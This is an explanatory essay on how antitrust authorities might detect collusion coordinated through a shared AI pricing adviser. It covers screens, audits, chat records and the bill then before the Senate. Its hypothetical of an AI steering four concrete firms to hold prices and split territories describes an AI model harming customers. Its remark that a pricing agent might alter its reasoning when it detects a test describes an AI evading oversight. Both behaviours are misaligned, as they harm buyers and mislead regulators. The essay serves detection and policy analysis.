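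If an employee knows of an agreement, whistleblower rewards could expose it sooner. King & Spalding's *The Antitrust Division's New Whistleblower Rewards Program* points out that employees now have a reason to approach the government before their company finishes its own investigation. This helps in cases where executives made a promise, which were already the easiest to discover.

### What customers and reporters could see

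Builders would see the price of concrete rise from $150 to $160, or about 7%. As regular industrial buyers, they should be fairly good at spotting this. But a rise in cement or fuel prices in the same month might also explain the increase. Identical quotations from the four companies would not look new, because all four charged about the same before.

Builders would have even less evidence of coordination if the AI prevented a price cut. Suppose cement becomes cheaper to make, and four companies each deciding alone would have lowered their price to $140. The AI advises each of them to stay at $150, and they do. Builders lose the same $10, but they see no price change that might make them complain.

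A fifth concrete company that did not use the AI would probably keep quiet too. It could charge $159 and win extra customers.

To uncover the coordination, reporters would need documents, a source or a public boast like the one in RealPage's promotional video. The developer of a general chatbot has no reason to advertise its product's effect on concrete prices and may not know about it. A reporter could open four accounts, pose as four concrete companies and compare the chatbot's answers. Matching answers would be newsworthy, but they would not show that the real companies had asked the same question or followed the advice.

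### Screens and false alarms

Besides bids that move together, authorities can screen for prices that stop responding to costs or for an abrupt change in how a firm sets its prices. For concrete, they would first have to collect the data, because the companies negotiate each price privately.

The larger problem is that coordinated markets are probably a small minority. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an authority screens 1,000 markets, of which 10 are coordinated. The screen catches 80% of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

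| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not coordinated | About 50 | About 940 | 990 |

Only about one in seven flagged markets is coordinated. Investigating 58 markets to find eight coordinated ones may be worthwhile if the first step is a request for old price quotations, but no judge should approve 58 dawn raids on that evidence.

A second test helps if it makes different mistakes. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, it would leave about six coordinated markets and two or three false alarms. But errors are rarely independent. For example, a jump in the price of cement could make concrete companies look suspicious on both tests.

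The result also depends heavily on how common coordination is, which nobody knows. With 100 coordinated markets instead of 10, the first screen would produce 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones. Some of the correct alarms would be for tacit collusion, which is legal.

### Whether a shared model leaves a pattern

Companies advised by the same model might behave alike in ways that a screen could detect. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had twenty language models from nineteen developers bid in simulated auctions, each under three sets of instructions. They removed the part of each bid that the details of the order could explain and compared what was left. For two copies of the same model, the remainders were still slightly correlated, at 0.053 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation between different models was practically zero.

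A screen that examines one company at a time would miss this coordination, because it shows up only when companies are compared. Even a screen that compares them might miss it. Xu and colleagues also studied a real auction market in which firms bid to assemble blocks of transactions for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Bidders with no known connection often behaved very similarly. To wrongly flag no more than 5% of such pairs, a screen would have to ignore correlations below 0.50, and perhaps below 0.81. The Ethereum bidders don't use language models, and other markets may be less noisy, but in a market like that one, a correlation of 0.053 would be too small to flag. More data would not help, because the innocent bidders really do behave alike.

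The most suspicious pairs in that market, with correlations of up to 0.992, each turned out to be one operator lawfully bidding under two names. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that authorities count the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to distinguish conspiracy from lawful common control by its pattern. They used an index that adds up the squares of the bidders' shares, so that four equal companies score 0.25 and a monopoly scores 1. Grouping 40 bidding names into 23 known operators raised the score from 0.07 to 0.23.

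For concrete, that would mean asking each company which AI it uses, much like the census of pricing software that Assad and colleagues wanted for petrol stations. Treating the four companies as one decision-maker would go too far, because their executives can reject the AI's advice. But asking which AI they use is easy and doesn't require anyone to suspect a crime first. It would mainly miss employees who consult an AI on a personal account without telling their employer.

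### Records that older cartels did not leave

GB eye and Trod had little reason to write to each other while their software worked, but an executive who relies on an AI adviser has to keep asking it questions. Coordination through the adviser would therefore produce text even when it ran smoothly. If the provider stores the conversations, investigators could see each question and recommendation, along with its date.

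Those conversations could settle who knew about the plan, which was the hardest issue in Eturas. If the AI had told an executive that the other three concrete companies were moving to $160, the record would show it, and the next question might show that the executive had read the answer. The record would also help an executive who had asked only about costs and demand. The AI's stated reasons are weaker evidence, as the pricing experiments showed.

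With a stored copy of the AI, investigators could also repeat one company's original question 500 times with the competitors' order books available and 500 times without them. They would need the repetition because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If, to use invented figures, the average recommendation were $160 with the order books and $152 without them, the pooled records would account for $8 of the price. Investigators can't rerun a person's decision this way, so nobody can establish what Trod's manager would have charged in 2011 if GB eye had never phoned.

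The reliability of such a test depends on how closely the copy matches the original system. Investigators would need the model, its instructions, the client's files, any notes the system had kept and the settings in force on the day, since Bichler and colleagues found that the way a firm deploys a model also affects its prices. Lee and Park favour testing pricing agents with hypothetical moves by rivals, but they note that an agent might change its reasoning if it detected the test.

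The third new kind of evidence is what the developer can see across clients. In the version where the AI steers one company out of the north and another out of the south, each company's records contain sensible advice about its own business. The pattern appears only when someone compares the four companies' conversations, and the developer may be the only party able to do that.

All this evidence can disappear. A provider may delete conversations after a few weeks, or promise business customers that it will not store them. GB eye confessed more than four years after its deal began. In that time, an AI provider might replace its model many times. A retired model is useful as evidence only if somebody kept it and the records needed to run it as before.

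### Tests for pricing programs

Several economists and computer scientists would rather test pricing programs before anyone complains. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, list the main proposals. An authority could read a program's source code, run it on standard test cases, or require sellers to attach a second program that keeps the first one competitive. They propose auditing the seller's records, which doesn't require access to the program.

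The audit measures regret, the profit a seller gave up by not choosing a different price. Suppose a concrete company has costs of $130 a cubic metre. It quotes $160 for 100 similar jobs of one cubic metre each, wins 40 of them and earns $1,200. At $150 it would have won 70 and earned $1,400. A company that was competing would have cut its price to $150, so a persistent regret of $200 suggests that something other than competition kept the price up.

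The authority can't observe how many jobs the company would have won at $150. Hartline, Long and Zhang's original proposal, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), therefore required the seller's program to try every price occasionally and record the probability of choosing each one. The 2025 version lets sellers avoid some prices, but it uses the assumption least favorable to the seller about what those prices would have earned.

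A seller can also pass the audit by overstating its costs. If the concrete company claims that a cubic metre costs $140, its profit appears to be $800 at $160 and only $700 at $150, so the high price looks competitive. Hartline and colleagues found the same weakness when they audited Q-learning programs that had reached high prices. The programs failed when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, but looked competitive when the auditor allowed for much higher costs. An authority would therefore have to investigate costs in each market before it could rely on the audit.

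The test also needs a lot of data. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives a formula for how many pricing decisions are enough to make it reliable. Halving the regret a seller is allowed to show quadruples that number, as does halving the minimum chance of trying each price. A petrol station that changes its price nine times a day could supply the data far sooner than a concrete company that bids for a few jobs a week.

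In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) propose a test that needs no information about costs or demand. An auditor takes a fixed copy of each seller's program and checks what price it would set in every possible situation. With two sellers and three prices (low, middle and high), there are nine situations. The auditor draws an arrow from each situation to the one that would follow.

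If the programs compete, all nine arrows in the drawing lead directly to both sellers charging the low price. In a typical collusive pair, both programs keep charging the high price. If one seller cuts its price, both charge the low price for a period and then return to the high one. Every route back to the high price passes through that punishment, which forms a bottleneck in the drawing. Among 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs with fifteen prices each, the size of the bottleneck had a correlation of 0.67 with the extra profit the programs earned.

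The test misses programs that respond to a price cut by keeping prices low permanently, because no route leads back to the high price. In the three-price market, 27 of the 28 stable strategy pairs that looked competitive were of this kind. Eschenbaum and Meylahn describe their method as a screen, not proof of collusion. A bottleneck can have an innocent cause, and the auditor must check that the copy matches the program the seller uses.

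Neither method suits a general AI adviser very well. If four companies selling concrete each had fifteen possible prices, an auditor would have to check 50,625 situations for a program that remembered one round, and more than 2.5 billion for one that remembered two. A language model's answer can depend on every word of a long conversation, so nobody could list all the situations. Its answer is also only advice, and here the regret audit has an advantage because it examines the prices a company actually charged, whoever chose them.

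Other proposals aim to prevent collusion. According to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), Ezrachi and Stucke have recommended limiting market transparency and the data that pricing algorithms may use. The paper's results support limiting the data, since the prices its simulated sellers reached depended strongly on what information they could react to.

### Who can demand the records

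An authority that has opened an investigation can generally compel companies to hand over documents, and it can seek them from an AI provider as well as from the suspects, but this power is of little use before anyone is suspicious. Private claimants in the United States usually cannot demand documents until a judge has allowed their case to continue. The Atlantic City hotel guests sued in 2023 and reached that point in July 2026. Companies in a lawsuit must normally preserve relevant records, but an AI developer that is not a party may not know that its records matter.

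The *Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill, would let the Attorney General or the Federal Trade Commission demand a written report on a pricing algorithm from anyone who uses or distributes it, normally within 30 days. The report would cover the algorithm's training data, its other inputs and any changes to it, and would be confidential, according to the bill-tracking site LegisTrack. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

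A general AI adviser could fall under the bill, which defines a pricing algorithm as any computational process that uses data to recommend or set "a price or commercial term" (U.S. Congress). Advice to charge $160 would count, but advice to postpone a new plant might not. The reports would describe the system but would not necessarily include clients' conversations. They would also be confidential, so builders and reporters could not use them to find problems that officials had missed.

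*Klobuchar, Colleagues Introduce Antitrust Legislation to Take On Algorithmic Price Fixing*, from Senator Klobuchar's office, says officials would use the audit power when there were concerns that an algorithm might be harming consumers. So this power, too, would mostly be used after someone already suspected a problem. The bill would also require companies that set prices by algorithm to disclose it, which might do more to raise suspicion in the first place.

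### Decisions other than prices

Most of these methods need many similar decisions to compare. A concrete company may quote hundreds of prices a year but decide whether to build a plant only once in a decade. If the AI advises all four companies to wait, an investigator has only four decisions to compare.

Suppose each of the four companies, deciding alone, had a 70% chance of waiting. All four would then wait about 24% of the time by coincidence. If one adviser in effect decided for all of them, they would all wait 70% of the time. Seeing all four wait therefore multiplies the odds of a common decision by about three, which is weak evidence when common decisions are rare. Three independent episodes of the same kind would multiply the odds by about 25, but they might take thirty years to occur.

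The 70% is also a guess. Economists can calculate roughly what competing sellers would charge by estimating costs and demand, but nobody has a comparable formula for how many plants four independent companies would build or which towns they would leave.

All four companies may also wait for ordinary reasons, such as high interest rates or the end of the region's largest building project. Separate advisers might not give different answers either. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Spiro in which three independently developed models made strongly correlated errors (0.77 to 0.78) in forecasting tasks, but different models showed almost no correlation in the bidding experiment. Xu and colleagues explain that good forecasts all approach the same truth, whereas an auction has no single right bid. Planning a plant depends heavily on forecasting demand, so companies with different AIs might still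 make the same plan.

The victims may not know that they have lost anything. A builder can compare this year's price with last year's, but has no way of knowing that another plant would otherwise have been built. An applicant whom four employers reject after using the same hiring test will probably blame bad luck or a weak application. Suppliers are better placed to notice. The owner of a quarry that loses all four concrete companies as customers in one spring knows the industry and would certainly ask why. Coordinated lobbying can also be easy to spot if companies submit nearly identical letters to a public consultation, but campaigning together is mostly legal in the United States.

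The developer's records may be the only good evidence of this kind of coordination. Investigators could ask a stored copy of the model whether it would have told a company to build a plant if the other three companies had not been clients. But they would need a reason to ask, and the absence of a new plant is unlikely to make them suspicious.

### Whether one developer is easier to watch

There is a good argument that a shared adviser makes coordination easier to discover. In an ordinary cartel, the evidence is spread among companies that all want to hide it, and the Lithuanian courts had to examine 30 travel agencies one by one. With a shared AI, one developer may hold every participant's records, and it may have less reason to hide them because it does not directly receive the extra $10 a cubic metre. RealPage's internal documents revealed the practices of many landlords at once, and one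 change to its software affects all its clients.

The argument shows more convincingly that coordination could be proved than that it would be noticed. RealPage advertised its pooled data for years before anyone sued, and it knew that its clients were competing landlords. The developer of a general-purpose AI has customers in every industry and may not know that four of them sell concrete within fifty miles of each other.

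The developer could search its own records for competitors that receive matching advice, but the search would raise false alarms, as any other screen does, and clients might object to the developer reading their plans. The developer also has a legal reason not to look. A firm that knows about a cartel and goes on helping it can share the liability, as AC-Treuhand did. A developer that never checks will find it easier to say that it did not know. An authority could reduce this problem by requiring the checks, or by promising leniency to developers that report what they find.

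The developer also would not know that some companies were using its model. Two of the concrete companies might buy their advice from a software firm that uses the model in its own product, and then the developer might see only the software firm's name. Others might download a freely available model and run it on their own computers, so its developer would have no conversations to hand over even though they were all taking advice from the same model.
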